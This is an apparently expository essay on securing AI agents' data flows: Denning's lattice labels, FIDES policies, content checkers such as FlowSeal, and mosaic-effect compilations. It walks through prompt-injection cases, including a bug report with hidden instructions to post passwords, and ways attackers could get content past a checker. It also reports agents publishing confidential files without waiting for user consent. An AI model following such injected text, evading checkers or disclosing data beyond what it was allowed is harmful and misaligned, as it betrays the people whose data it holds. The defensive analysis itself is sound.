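The mathematics comes from *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), in which Denning looked for a way to stop secrets from leaking indirectly. Most operating systems of the time checked whether a program could open a file, but not where it put the contents afterward. Denning labeled every piece of data with a security class and specified which classes may flow into which others. For example, public information may flow into a secret file, but secret information may not flow into a public one.

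Denning also needed a class for anything computed from several inputs. The join operation, written as ⊔ in papers on agents, supplies it. The join has to be strict enough for every input. Otherwise, a program that may not publish a secret number might still be allowed to publish the sum of that number and a public one, and it could then reveal the secret by adding zero. The join also has to be no stricter than necessary, so a place that may receive each input separately may also receive the combination. Denning showed that, under a few mild assumptions, security classes form a lattice, a kind of ordered set in which any two members have a join.

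When the labels are simple levels, their join is the most restrictive one, so Confidential ⊔ Secret = Secret. Joining any number of public labels gives public. The order of the inputs doesn't matter, so a memo gets the same label whichever source the agent opened first.

Labels can combine categories without ranking them. Denning gives the example of a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records, where anything derived from both medical and financial records may go only to places marked for both. Apache Atlas combines tags in the same way when it labels a table both PII and FINANCE.

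### Reader sets and paired labels

Costa and colleagues use a lattice in which each confidentiality label is a list of permitted readers. Suppose A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another. A summary of both takes the join of the two lists, which is their intersection:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

A is not allowed to read the second document and D is not allowed to read the first, so neither may read the summary. A shorter list of permitted readers is a stricter label, and a list containing everyone means the data is public. If two documents' lists have nobody in common, nobody may read a result that combines them.

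For integrity, the corresponding operation is a union. If A, B and C could have written to one document and B, C and D to the other, any of the four could have influenced the summary. In practice, FIDES uses just two integrity values, trusted and untrusted.

FIDES gives each item a pair of labels and joins each half separately. An answer based on a search of the company database and a search of the web gets this label:

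(trusted, private) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, private)

Neither input is stricter overall, but the result takes the stricter half of each, making it the most restricted of the four possible pairs. This is justified because the agent now holds secrets alongside text that an attacker may have written. Denning described a similar construction in ADEPT, an early time-sharing system that paired a military secrecy level with a set of categories for projects and areas.

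### How FIDES carries a label through a task

In its basic form, the method of Costa and colleagues adds labels to the ordinary agent loop as follows:

1. The software labels the user's request. The default is trusted and public.
2. Each tool labels the results it returns. It can put one label on the whole result or a different one on each field. An email's sender address could be trusted, for instance, because mail servers can authenticate it, while the body of the same email is untrusted.
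3. The software adds the result to the context and joins its label with the context's current label.
4. The model reads the context and requests a tool call. That request, including every argument the model wrote, takes the label of the whole context.
5. The software compares the labels on the request with the tool's policy. If they don't satisfy the policy, the tool doesn't run.
6. If the tool runs, the software labels whatever it writes, along with the result it returns. This label is the join of the request's label, the arguments' labels and the labels of everything the tool may have read.

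The loop then continues from step 3. After *n* tool results, the context's label is

request ⊔ result 1 ⊔ result 2 ⊔ … ⊔ result *n*

A saved memo gets its label in step 6. This label is the formal counterpart of the one Copilot copies to a new document, but it is based on every source in the context, including web pages and messages that no office labeling system has tagged.

The most-restrictive rule becomes imprecise at step 4. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests research on softer labels that would estimate how much information an output carries about each input. It also raises the question of which parts of a context should have separate labels, given that the model processes them all as one stream of text. Until someone solves these problems, the most-restrictive rule is the safe choice because, as long as the starting labels are right, it can make a memo's label too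 strict but not too lenient.

The context's label changes with its contents, but a recipient's permissions have to stay fixed. In Denning's military example, if a user's clearance rose the way a file's label does, an uncleared user could gain a top secret clearance by reading top secret data.

### Policies on actions and readers

FIDES needs two policies, which Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, call "trusted action" and "permitted flow".

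- **Trusted action.** A tool with serious consequences may run only if the labels on the request and its arguments are trusted. This keeps text from an unknown author from steering a payment or a password change.
- **Permitted flow.** A tool may send information only if everyone who would receive it is on the information's list of permitted readers. The recipients could be the addressees of an email or the members of a group chat.

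Tools that do neither kind of thing need no policy. For the others, a company can require a particular policy, both, or either one. In their tests, Costa and colleagues applied a version of the trusted-action policy to sending money. They let the agent send an email that satisfied either policy, but required both for adding participants to a calendar event.

The "either" option is called robust declassification. Its rationale is that if nothing untrusted has entered the context, no attacker can have prompted the agent to share the information, so the user presumably wanted to share it. Microsoft gives a sample policy of this kind for posting to a Teams channel. The post goes ahead if the context is trusted. If not, the software checks whether every member of the channel is a permitted reader of the message. If so, the post goes ahead. Otherwise the software asks the user for approval and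 lists the accounts that would gain access.

This option protects against attackers but not against the model's own mistakes. Suppose an agent that has read only trusted company files attaches the wrong one to an email for the partner. The context is trusted, so the software sends the email. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a model can misread its instructions even when all its data is trusted. A company that also wants its labels to catch these mistakes has to require the permitted-flow policy for email even when the context is trusted.

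### The memo's label in Cases A, B and C

Suppose the company labels web pages (untrusted, everyone) and its internal price list (trusted, sales team). The employee's request gets FIDES's default label, which is (trusted, everyone) in this notation. The partner isn't on the sales team.

In Case A, the agent reads the request and twelve web pages:

(trusted, everyone) ⊔ (untrusted, everyone) = (untrusted, everyone)

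In Case B, it also reads the price list:

(untrusted, everyone) ⊔ (trusted, sales team) = (untrusted, sales team)

In Case C, one of the twelve pages contains hidden instructions. It has the same label as the other eleven, so the memo gets the same label as in Case A. Whether the email goes out depends on the policy the company has chosen:

| Case | Memo's label | Permitted flow | Trusted action | Either policy |
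|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | untrusted, everyone | Sent | Stopped | Sent |
| B | untrusted, sales team | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| C | untrusted, everyone | Sent | Stopped | Sent |

The permitted-flow policy lets the partner receive the summary of public prices in Case A. A workspace that labels everything Confidential would have blocked it. In Case B, the policy stops the memo containing the phrase "12 percent below ours", and the software doesn't have to recognize that the phrase gives away a price. The policy would also stop the memo if the agent had opened the price list but used nothing from it.

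The trusted-action policy stops the email in all three cases, because any use of the open web makes the context untrusted. A research agent would therefore have to ask a person to approve nearly every email.

The outcome in Case C depends on what the hidden instructions ask for. If they lead the agent to open the price list, the memo gets the same label as in Case B and stays inside the company. If they tell the agent to report false prices, the memo goes to the partner with those prices in it. Costa and colleagues found similar attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark, including one that tells the agent to recommend a particular destination to the user. They don't count these as breaches because the attacks neither change which tools the agent calls nor reveal any secrets. The text still carries its untrusted label, which an application could show to the reader.

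The trusted-action policy can also cause trouble when the agent saves the memo, which it has to do before emailing it. In Costa and colleagues' tests, the agent could create a file only from a trusted context. Under that setting, an agent that had read the twelve pages directly would need approval to save even the harmless memo in Case A. FIDES can often avoid this by hiding untrusted text from the main model. A company could also let agents create new files from untrusted contexts and rely on the files' saved labels to restrict their later use. Kim and colleagues attach labels to the file itself rather than to its name or path, so the label still applies when an agent reaches the file by a different path.

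The order in which the agent reads its sources doesn't affect the final label, but it does affect what the agent can do along the way. Microsoft describes a rule for tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside software. If a tool only reads data but reaches beyond the company's own systems, as a web search does, the software allows the call only when all its arguments are public. In Case B, an agent that finishes its searches before opening the price list can complete a draft without interruption. If it opens the price list first, every later query carries the sales team's label, and the software would refuse it or ask for approval. This check covers the revealing search queries that a location label misses.

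### A fooled model and a refused comment

FIDES has been an experimental feature of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, since May 2026. The documentation's main example is the bug report whose hidden instructions ask for the project's passwords. The visible part is an ordinary complaint about a failed build on a Mac. The hidden part is made to look like a system message. It says that the user maintains the project and has already authorized access to its secrets, and it tells the agent not to mention the instruction in its reply.

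The comment tool accepts only public material. The developers have put the tool that reads bug reports on a list of tools that may run in any context, since an agent that couldn't read untrusted reports would be useless for this job. With the model reading the report directly and believing every word of it, the attack goes like this:

| What the agent does | Context's label afterward | What the software does |
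|---|---|---|
| Reads the bug report | untrusted, public | Allows it |
| Opens the password file | untrusted, private | Allows it |
| Tries to post the passwords | untrusted, private | Refuses, or asks a person |

The software lets the agent open the password file because reading alone sends nothing outside. A ban on reading private material would also stop the agent from quoting private source code in an internal note, which it may need to do. The software checks the label when private material is about to reach a public page, because only then is there a danger.

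The leak fails even though the attacker has fooled the model, because the check doesn't depend on the model's judgment. The model chooses which tool to call and what to write, but the software works out the label from the tools that have returned data and applies the comment tool's limit regardless of what the text contains. The attacker's claim that access is "pre-authorized" therefore doesn't change the label. Nor would translating the passwords, spelling them backward or hiding them in a poem, because the comment would still come from a private context.

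Kim and colleagues tested their shell against this kind of attacker with 19 prompt-injection attacks. They assumed that the attacker controlled everything the model wrote after the injection reached it. None succeeded, even though no person was there to approve or refuse anything. FIDES also stopped every AgentDojo attack that violated its policies. These results are expected, since a defense that doesn't rely on the model's judgment should still work when the attacker controls the model.

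The confidentiality limit doesn't prevent every misuse of the comment tool. If the hidden text asked only for a rude or misleading reply, and the context held nothing private, the limit would allow the comment. Costa and colleagues likewise note that permitted flow limits the damage an injection can do but doesn't prevent the injection. To stop unwanted comments as well, the developers would have to require a trusted context, and the agent would then need someone's approval to answer any bug report it had read directly.

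The settings in the example also turn a refusal into a request for approval. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the user sees which tool the software stopped and which label caused it, and can then override the decision. The software guarantees only that it will ask before posting the comment, so a user who approves without looking would still post the passwords.

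Researchers have demonstrated a similar attack on coding assistants connected to GitHub. As Microsoft describes it, an outsider posts an issue in a company's public repository asking for information from its private one. An employee's agent with access to both reads the issue and posts the private information as a public comment. With labels, the agent's context is marked untrusted when it reads the issue and private when it reads the private repository, and a policy prevents an agent with both labels from posting publicly. An agent that works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, never has both labels and can finish without asking anyone.

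### Explicit secrecy

Costa and colleagues show that this kind of tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Imagine two versions of a company's stored data, d₁ and d₂, that agree on everything public but may differ in their secrets. Let *g* stand for the combined effect of one particular sequence of tool calls. Explicit secrecy requires that

if d₁ and d₂ look the same to the public, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) also look the same to the public.

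Suppose the company's price is $100 in one version and $110 in the other. A sequence that copied the price into an email to the partner would send a different email in each version, so the system must not allow it. If a sequence satisfies the property, an outsider can't use its public results to rule out either price.

The definition compares the two versions for the same sequence of calls, so it doesn't cover what an outsider could learn from the agent's choice of sequence. Denning called this an implicit flow. In her example, a program sets *b* to 0 if a secret value *a* is 0, and otherwise does nothing. If *b* started as 1, anyone who looks at it afterward can tell whether *a* was 0, even when the program didn't touch *b*.

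An agent could leak a price in the same way. Suppose an employee asks it to send the partner a premium brochure if the company's price is above $95 and a budget brochure if it isn't. Both brochures are public. The agent checks the price list and attaches a brochure from storage. If the software passes the brochure by reference, the brochure keeps its public label, and sending it satisfies the permitted-flow policy. The brochure contains no text from the price list, but a partner who knew the rule would learn whether the price was above $95.

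Costa and colleagues describe the information leaked this way as limited. One choice between two brochures reveals one yes-or-no answer, but ten such choices could distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 prices, so the limit depends on how many choices an outsider can observe. To arrange a long series of choices, an attacker would have to get instructions into the context, which would make the context untrusted. The trusted-action policy would then stop the emails, but the permitted-flow policy alone would not.

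It is hard for the software to catch implicit flows as a program runs, even by updating labels more carefully. Denning used a short program by Fenton, another computer security researcher, to show why. The program has a secret value *a* and two public values, *b* and *c*, both initially false. If *a* is false, it sets *c* to true. Then, if *c* is false, it sets *b* to true. The software raises a value's label whenever a secret determines what the program writes there.

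| Secret *a* | What happens to *c* | What happens to *b* |
|---|---|---|
| True | Stays false, with a public label | Becomes true, with a public label |
| False | Becomes true, with a secret label | Stays false, with a public label |

In both cases *b* ends up equal to the secret, but its label is still public. The software missed the leak because it updates labels only when something happens, and here the information lies partly in what didn't happen. Denning proposed analyzing the program in advance and raising the labels on everything it might have changed. That is possible with a short program, but nobody can list in advance every action that a language model might take or leave out.

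A change of label can itself reveal information. Denning pointed out that if a file disappears from a user's view because its label has risen, the user learns that something secret went into it. Similarly, a partner who expected the memo and never got it might guess that the agent had opened a confidential file.

A stronger property, non-interference, would also rule out leaks through the agent's choices. Costa and colleagues decided against it because an agent that had called any tool that might read secrets could essentially no longer call any tool that might write somewhere public. They note that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on Android phones, are also limited to explicit secrecy. Their model leaves out the timing of an agent's actions and the size of its network messages, so someone watching the company's network traffic might learn something from those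 too.

### Starting labels and the employee's request

All of this assumes the starting labels are correct. If someone has marked the internal price list public, FIDES will label the memo in Case B public and let the agent send it. Costa and colleagues assume that data arrives with a label or that the software can infer one. For an email, they infer that the permitted readers are the sender and the recipients. This can be too strict, since one of them may already have shared the email more widely. A tool without a label gets a default one, which may be wrong for the data the tool returns.

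The tools also have to report accurately what they read and wrote. Kolluri and colleagues state that they trust the user, the main model and the tools' code, and treat only the data sources as possibly hostile. That is a strong assumption for a command line, where an agent can run almost any program. Kim and colleagues point out that a command can read a file without showing its contents to the model. An agent could therefore copy the price list into a public folder without changing the context's label, because no price entered the context. Their shell handles this case by keeping its own record of each command's inputs.

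The assumption that matters most for the memo is that the user's request is trusted and public, because this request mentions the company's unannounced plan. In Case A, the plan gets out only if the agent repeats it in the memo. Case C could be worse, since the hidden instructions could tell the agent to email the employee's request to a stranger. The permitted-flow policy would allow that email because the request is labeled public. Only a policy that required a trusted context would stop it.

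The company could instead label the request as readable only by employees. The join would then limit the memo to employees, and neither the partner nor the stranger would receive the plan. But the context would be private from the first step. If the company also allowed only public arguments in web searches, the software would refuse the agent's first search or ask someone to approve it. The employee could avoid the whole problem by leaving the plan out of the request, since the agent doesn't need it to summarize a competitor's prices.

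## The case for labeling by what the document says

Under a content rule, the memo's label depends only on whether the memo reveals the unannounced plan, so a company doesn't have to decide whether the employee's request is public or private.

The argument for the rule is that a leak does damage only through what somebody learns from reading the memo. The partner sees only the memo, not the agent's context or the list of files it opened. On this view, the sources are indirect evidence about the text, and the company can check the text itself. Suppose the agent opened the internal price list, found it irrelevant and wrote only about the competitor. Nothing in that memo can hurt the company, but FIDES would still give it the price list's label.

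A content rule also works when nobody knows where a document came from. Many office files, paragraphs pasted from chats and tables exported from a data warehouse have no label to pass on. A scanner can read all of these, and can read them again after someone edits them. If an employee deletes the sentence in a memo saying that a competitor's price is "12 percent below ours", the next scan will find the memo harmless, whereas an inherited label stays until someone changes it.

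Labeling by what a document says requires a list of what is secret, like a government classification guide, and a person or system to compare each document with that list.

### Three kinds of checker

Data loss prevention software has long done this by matching patterns. A payment card number, for example, has a typical length and ends in a check digit. The software doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The total has to be a multiple of 10. For 4111 1111 1111 1111, a number that developers use for testing, the sum is

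8 + (7 × 2) + (8 × 1) = 30

so the number passes. About one random 16-digit number in ten would pass too, so scanners often look for a nearby word such as "Visa" or "expires" before raising an alarm.

Pattern matching is fast and predictable, but it only finds text with a fixed form, which a business plan doesn't have. Prices do have one, but a rule that blocked every dollar amount would block any memo about prices. Pattern matching also misses a card number that is written out in words, split between two messages or encoded as other characters.

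A similarity check compares the draft with text the company already wants to protect. The simplest version looks for shared runs of words. A memo that copies the sentence "The company will enter this market next spring" shares all four of its five-word runs. A memo that says "Our launch there is due in April" shares none of them, even though it reveals more by naming the month.

Another version uses embeddings. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The software then scores two vectors *a* and *b* by the cosine of the angle between them:

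similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A score near 1 means the texts are closely related, so this method catches many rewordings. But Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, point out that it fails on short or restructured outputs, where the score has little to do with how much has leaked. If a partner asks whether the company charges more than $95 and the agent answers "Yes", the answer leaks pricing information but doesn't resemble a price list. False positives are also likely. A summary of a competitor's public prices may score high against the company's own price list because both concern the same kind of product.

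The third kind of checker is a language model that receives the protected records together with the draft and decides whether the draft reveals anything from them. Given the price list, the model can calculate $100 from $88 and "12 percent below ours." It is slower and costs more than a pattern match, and its mistakes are harder to predict. Shim and colleagues found that their own checker failed mainly when an agent reworded a sensitive value or buried it in a longer sentence. It also blocked some harmless messages that mentioned a protected record by name without revealing its contents.

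For the memo, one would expect roughly these results:

| Text in the draft | Pattern matching | Similarity to protected text | Model with the protected records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's card number | Caught | Caught if the customer file is protected | Caught if the customer file is protected |
| A row copied from the price list | Probably missed | Caught | Caught |
| "12 percent below ours" | Missed | Probably missed | Probably caught |
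| The price list in an encoded form | Missed | Missed | Uncertain |
| The plan, if nobody has registered it | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Encoding is a weakness of the content rule because a checker has to recognize the sensitive information in every form the agent might give it, while a source label stays on the memo however the agent encodes the words.

Agents also send things that aren't text. Ferreira (2026), in *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations*, reported on a leak whose victims included Fortune 500 companies and a frontier AI lab. A checker would have to extract the text from a screenshot before comparing it with anything.

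### Can the agent judge for itself?

Recent tests suggest that telling the agent to keep confidential material out of the memo, instead of using a separate checker, is a weak control, even though the agent is itself a language model and has already read the files.

The data security company Cyberhaven had five models prepare and publish a report on six months of product performance. The agents had access to internal documents, including confidential board papers and customer data. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reports that the agents made confidential information public in 87 of 100 runs. Three open-weight models did so in 57 of 60 runs, and the other two models in 30 of 40. In 16 runs, the open-weight models published entire confidential files.

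The agents often recognized that the material was confidential and published it anyway. Cyberhaven had programmed a simulated user to answer requests for permission by telling the agent to use its own judgment. But in 69 of the 87 leaks, the agent had not raised the relevant material with the user, and in 54 it published before the user had responded at all.

Accounts of the test differ on what the agents were told. 商傳媒's *資安研究曝 AI Agent 執勤漏洞 近九成測試恐洩露機密* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, names the models as DeepSeek, Kimi K3, Qwen, Claude and GPT-6.1, and reports that the prompts explicitly asked for confidentiality. Business Quarter mentions only that the documents were identified as confidential. The agents' failure would be worse if they ignored a direct instruction than if they overlooked a marking.

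Cyberhaven sells a form of source tracking, so it benefits from evidence that agents can't be left to judge content. In early November, a press release from Cyberhaven (2026) announced the launch of a product for securing the data that agents handle, and the company's *Prevent AI Agent Data Exfiltration* describes its tools as built on data lineage. Cyberhaven did not include its own product in the test. People reviewed 29 of the runs, confirmed a leak in every one, and agreed with the automated classification in 26. The finding that these agents leaked looks solid, but the 87 percent rate comes from one simulated company and one task that ended in publication, and it may not hold for other work.

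Academic benchmarks show lower rates of the same kind of failure. Researchers at Microsoft, which also sells labeling software, and China's Huazhong University of Science and Technology built CI-Work, a set of 125 simulated office tasks for agents. According to AI Accelerator Institute's *Is your most capable AI agent also your biggest data leak*, models including GPT-5, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-R1 violated privacy rules at rates between 15.8 and 50.9 percent. All of these models are now old. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, describes a task in which an agent negotiating a software renewal correctly gave the vendor current usage figures and competitor benchmarks, but also disclosed the company's negotiating tactics, its contingency budget and a planned acquisition. Agents that completed more of their tasks often committed more violations.

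That trade-off does not hold for every model. On AgentCIBench, a benchmark from the language technology group UKP Lab in Darmstadt, Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model rated both capable and careful. GPT-5.4 also leaked comparatively little, but mainly because it refused 41.9 percent of the time. A newer model might do better than either, but a company would have to test it on its own tasks before relying on it.

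An agent's judgment can also depend on how someone phrases the request. TechRepublic's *‘Agents of Chaos’* describes a two-week study in which researchers from several American universities tried to break agents that had email, file access and persistent memory. Some agents refused a direct request for personal data but then released the same data, including Social Security numbers and medical details, when asked to forward the email containing it.

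In both this study and Cyberhaven's test, agents showed some ability to identify sensitive material but failed to act on it while working on another task. A model whose only task is to compare a draft with a list of secrets might therefore catch secrets that the agent would let through.

### A checker outside the conversation

Shim and colleagues tested that idea with a system called FlowSeal. In their fictional running example, Jane Thompson's agent holds Mark Evans's mental health diagnosis, and Mark's ex-wife, Emily, wants it.

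The researchers began with a defense from earlier work, a prompt that orders the agent to behave as a strict state machine. When a request for information arrives, the agent must check who sent it, ask the data's owner for consent and wait for a reply. The prompt worked well against the attacks its designers had in mind, such as false claims of urgency and forged consent, which extracted no more than 3 percent of the sensitive items. But the agent starts the procedure only if it recognizes a request for information, so the researchers devised three attacks that don't look like one:

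- **Shared page.** Emily invites the agent to contribute its section to a joint document.
- **Clean-up.** Emily supplies a mixture of true and invented entries about Mark and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones. The agent writes nothing secret, but the entries it leaves in place are the true ones. This resembles Denning's implicit flows, in which information escapes through what a program doesn't do.
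- **Two channels.** The request arrives by email while the disclosure happens on a shared page, so the agent doesn't connect them.

None of these involves prompt injection or a compromised tool. FlowSeal defends against them in the following steps:

1. Before the agent starts work, the data's owner registers each private record with its text, its category and the people who may receive it. Software can also fill in the registry from existing access lists and contacts.
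2. When the agent tries to write or send something, separate code intercepts the call and looks up the recipient. Approved recipients get the message, and blacklisted ones don't.
3. For anyone else, the code makes a fresh call to a language model. The model receives the proposed text and the full text of the protected records that this recipient may not see. It receives nothing from the conversation.
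4. The model answers SAFE or BLOCKED. It must block text that reveals, confirms, denies, paraphrases or summarizes a protected record. It gives no explanation, because an explanation could itself leak something.
5. If the answer is BLOCKED, the agent can rewrite the text or ask the owner for consent.

FlowSeal treats every registered record as a possible source from the beginning, so the checker can catch a secret even if the software has no record of the agent reading it. The rule isn't based purely on content, because the registry takes each record's owner and permitted readers from the system that stores it. Model judges that rely on traced sources can also lower a label.

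The researchers ran each attack three times on each of 105 scenarios. The first three rows below show the average share of sensitive items that leaked, and the last shows the share of harmless requests that the agent fulfilled.

| Test | State-machine prompt | Output filter without the registry | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared page | 52.2% | 62.2% | 0.5% |
| Clean-up | 75.6% | 54.2% | 2.3% |
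| Two channels | 43.8% | 63.9% | 2.2% |
| Harmless requests fulfilled | 44.7% | 25.1% | 72.4% |

The output filter is the closest thing in the study to a checker that reads only the outgoing text. It classifies each message under rules about sharing no more than necessary, and it leaked more than half the secrets while failing three-quarters of the harmless requests. The comparison is a little unfair because the researchers switched off a second filter, for incoming messages, that the designers had paired with it. Still, the result suggests that a content checker needs to be told which secrets to look for.

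The best evidence for the content rule comes from a test in which the researchers replaced FlowSeal's checker with blanket decisions. With a blanket refusal for unknown recipients, only 1.3 percent of the secrets leaked in the shared-page attack, but the agent fulfilled none of the harmless requests. A strict source rule has the same effect when an agent holds private records and nobody will approve an exception. With blanket approval, the agent fulfilled 79.4 percent of the harmless requests and leaked 24.9 percent of the secrets. The checker kept most of the protection of blanket refusal and most of the usefulness of blanket approval. In one harmless scenario, Emily asks for general advice on supporting Mark as a co-parent, and the checker allows a reply about community groups and self-care even though the agent holds Mark's diagnosis.

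The setup exaggerates the harm of a blanket refusal, because every recipient counted as unknown and the simulated owners ignored all requests for consent. In a separate test, where the owners would have agreed to share, FlowSeal delivered 32.7 percent of the authorized records, compared with 61.0 to 85.6 percent under the other defenses tested. Agents using FlowSeal also asked for consent less often. So FlowSeal handles harmless text well but often withholds private text that the owner is willing to release.

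The main tests used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent. Leakage in the shared-page attack stayed below 2 percent when the researchers switched to GPT-4.1-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are cheap, older models, so current agents might leak less without any defense, and a current model might make a better checker. FlowSeal added 1.7 cents to the average cost of a run and 37 percent to the latency.

A smaller trial used real Gmail and Notion accounts containing invented data. The clean-up attack extracted 34.7 percent of the secrets from an agent whose only protection was advice from another model, and none from an agent using FlowSeal. The advisory model had read the attacker's page, which described the exchange as medical coordination, and treated it as such. But the trial counted a leak only if a secret appeared word for word, so it could not have detected the paraphrases that FlowSeal's checker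 is most likely to miss.

Shim and colleagues also prove that a private record can reach an unauthorized recipient only if the checker wrongly returns SAFE. This guarantee is weaker than the one Costa and colleagues gave for FIDES, which holds regardless of what any model outputs. In one recorded run, the checker approved a vague rewrite that the agent had submitted in advance, then blocked the agent's attempt to post it. The block prevented a leak, but a company could hardly count on the checker making its error on the first check rather than the second.

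### The memo under a content rule

In Case A, where the agent reads only public pages, a good content checker lets the memo go to the partner. If the memo repeats the employee's unannounced plan, the checker blocks it, but only if someone has registered the plan. Running the same check on web searches can also block a query that reveals the plan.

The result in Case B depends on what the agent took from the internal price list. If it took nothing, the memo rightly goes out. If the memo says "12 percent below ours", a pattern matcher would miss the comparison and a similarity check probably would too, but a model given the price list would probably catch it. The agent could then drop that sentence and send the rest, giving the partner the public prices without revealing the company's own. For an ordinary office memo, this is a better result than location or source labels produce alone.

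Case C is harder. If the hidden instructions tell the agent to report false prices, the checker passes the memo because it contains no secrets, so the company still needs integrity labels.

An attacker who instructs the agent to steal the price list can also tell it how to get past the checker. The agent could encode the prices or spread them over several messages. Shim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might split one fact into pieces that each look harmless. The draft could also contain text meant to persuade the checker to answer SAFE. FlowSeal hides the conversation from the checker but has to show it the draft, and a deceived agent writes whatever the attacker wants. The study excluded prompt injection, so its low leakage figures don't cover this case. A source label would stop all these attacks once the agent had opened the price list, as long as the list was labeled correctly.

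### Secrets nobody has registered

The usual objection to the content rule is that a checker must already know what is secret. In one test, FlowSeal released a health detail that nobody had registered, because the checker had no record to compare it with.

Defenders can reply that source labels also work only if someone has already identified the sensitive material, and that the registry at least puts those decisions in one place.

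The reply is only partly right, because labeling by source requires less knowledge. The company has to know that a file is private, but not which of its sentences matter. It can also treat every unlabeled internal file as private until someone decides otherwise. A content rule releases any text that matches nothing on its list, which reverses Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default, and the resulting mistakes go unreported. Blocking everything the checker doesn't recognize would restore the default but would also stop the harmless memo. Even a complete list of secret facts would not settle every case, since a reader can sometimes infer something sensitive from facts that are harmless individually.

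A company could fill the registry automatically by entering every document that outsiders have no permission to read. The checker would then depend on the same permissions and labels as a source rule, including any mistakes in them. FlowSeal also gives the model the full text of each protected record, which is practical for three diagnoses but not for a million files, so the software would have to select the relevant ones. If it selected the files the agent had opened, it would need the record of sources that the content rule was meant to avoid.

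Registration suits price lists, customer files and medical records, which already exist as documents with known owners. It suits the unannounced plan less well, because the plan may exist only in a few people's heads and in the sentence the employee typed to the agent. To protect it, someone would have to enter it in the registry before any employee mentioned it, which would create another copy of a secret that few people are supposed to know.

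## Whether a document made only from public sources is itself public

In Case A, FIDES labels the memo public by default because all its inputs are public. But the join depends only on who may read each input, even though a reader can sometimes learn more from twelve pages together than from any one of them. A model can also infer things that no page states, and the choice of pages can show why somebody wanted the memo.

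### Harmless facts that add up

Suppose an employee asks an agent to gather public information on the company's hiring, building permits and suppliers, as background for a partner. The agent finds a job advertisement for battery chemists, a permit with the address of a new plant, and a supplier's press release with a delivery date. Together, these may show what the company will make, where and when, even though nobody made a mistake in publishing any of them. Intelligence analysts call this the mosaic effect.

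*Executive Order 13526* (2009), issued by the Obama administration, lets US officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an "additional association or relationship" that no single item reveals and that itself meets the standards for classification. One of those standards is that an official with classification authority must be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could cause. A compilation therefore can't be classified just because it is long or useful. The order is still in use, and the office that supervises classification cited it in an August notice on appeals (ISOO, 2026).

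In derivative classification, writers copy marks from their sources, but public sources have no marks to copy. Unless a classification guide already lists the combination of information, someone with classification authority has to make a new decision about the finished document. A writer who lacks that authority but suspects the document should be classified must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. If officials have significant doubt about the need to classify the document, they must leave it unclassified. An office could adopt both parts of this procedure by briefly holding a memo that raises concern and releasing it unless somebody can identify a harm it would cause.

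Not everyone finds the rule natural. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, first published as an article in 1992, begins by granting that it might seem obvious that officials should not classify compilations of unclassified items. A critic can add that if the assembled items reveal a secret, somebody should have classified one of them in the first place. That is good advice for an agency that hasn't released its facts yet, but it doesn't help a company whose agent reads the open web, because the company can't withdraw a supplier's press release and can control only the assembled document.

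The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), protecting a compilation that need not reveal any new relationship. A CBS correspondent and a press group had asked the FBI for its criminal-history record, or "rap sheet", on Charles Medico, whose family's company had been described by a state commission as dominated by organized crime figures. The journalists wanted only matters of public record, and court records usually document arrests, convictions and sentences. The Court still ruled that the FBI must not release the sheet, because its release could reasonably be expected to invade Medico's privacy without justification.

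The Court based this on what it called the sheet's "practical obscurity". The individual events were public, but 47 states restricted access to summaries of them. The Department of Justice's guidance on the ruling quotes the Court's description of rap sheets as compilations of "otherwise hard-to-obtain information". On this reasoning, gathering the records in one place is enough to affect someone's privacy, even if a patient search would have turned up the same information.

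The case concerned a government file and a privacy exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, so it doesn't determine how a company should label a memo. Its reasoning is also awkward to apply to agents, which remove most of the labor that kept such records obscure. A summary of twelve price pages now seems to need less protection, since any outsider with an agent could make the same one. That argument is less convincing for a dossier on a person, because a finished dossier can reach people who would never have thought to ask for one.

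The US federal definition of a trade secret includes compilations, which gives companies a commercial reason to hold some back. The owner must take reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have economic value because others who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. A table of a rival's prices collected weekly for three years, including prices that have since disappeared from the web, might qualify even though every entry was once public, while a summary of twelve pages that are online today probably wouldn't. If an agent marks the three-year table Public and emails it to a partner with no duty to keep it confidential, the company may lose the protection.

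Agents readily make such connections and write them down. For *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built 1,000 tasks in which no single tool result supports a sensitive conclusion but two or more together do. The agent can finish each task without stating the conclusion. In their example, an assistant preparing an expense report sees a restaurant charge, a calendar entry for the lunch, a contact card for a competitor's recruiter and a search about non-compete clauses. It then sends the user's manager a report suggesting that the user is looking for a job.

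Across six models, including GPT-5.4, the agents completed 98.0 percent of the tasks and disclosed the conclusion in 88.6 percent. The disclosure rate rose from 78.7 percent for conclusions that required two results to 93.4 percent for those that required five. Telling four of the models to include only what the task required lowered the rate from 81.4 to 69.8 percent with their reasoning mode on, but by only about two points with it off.

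The records were synthetic, and many stood for private data such as bank statements, so the test is better evidence about the agents' habits than about public web pages. The researchers also designed every task to contain a sensitive conclusion, and warn that their results don't show how often the problem arises in real use.

A source-based system could restrict particular combinations in advance. Denning's lattice allows categories, so a company could put building permits in one category and supplier announcements in another. Anyone could receive a document with either category, but only employees could receive one with both:

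{permits} ⊔ {suppliers} = {permits, suppliers}

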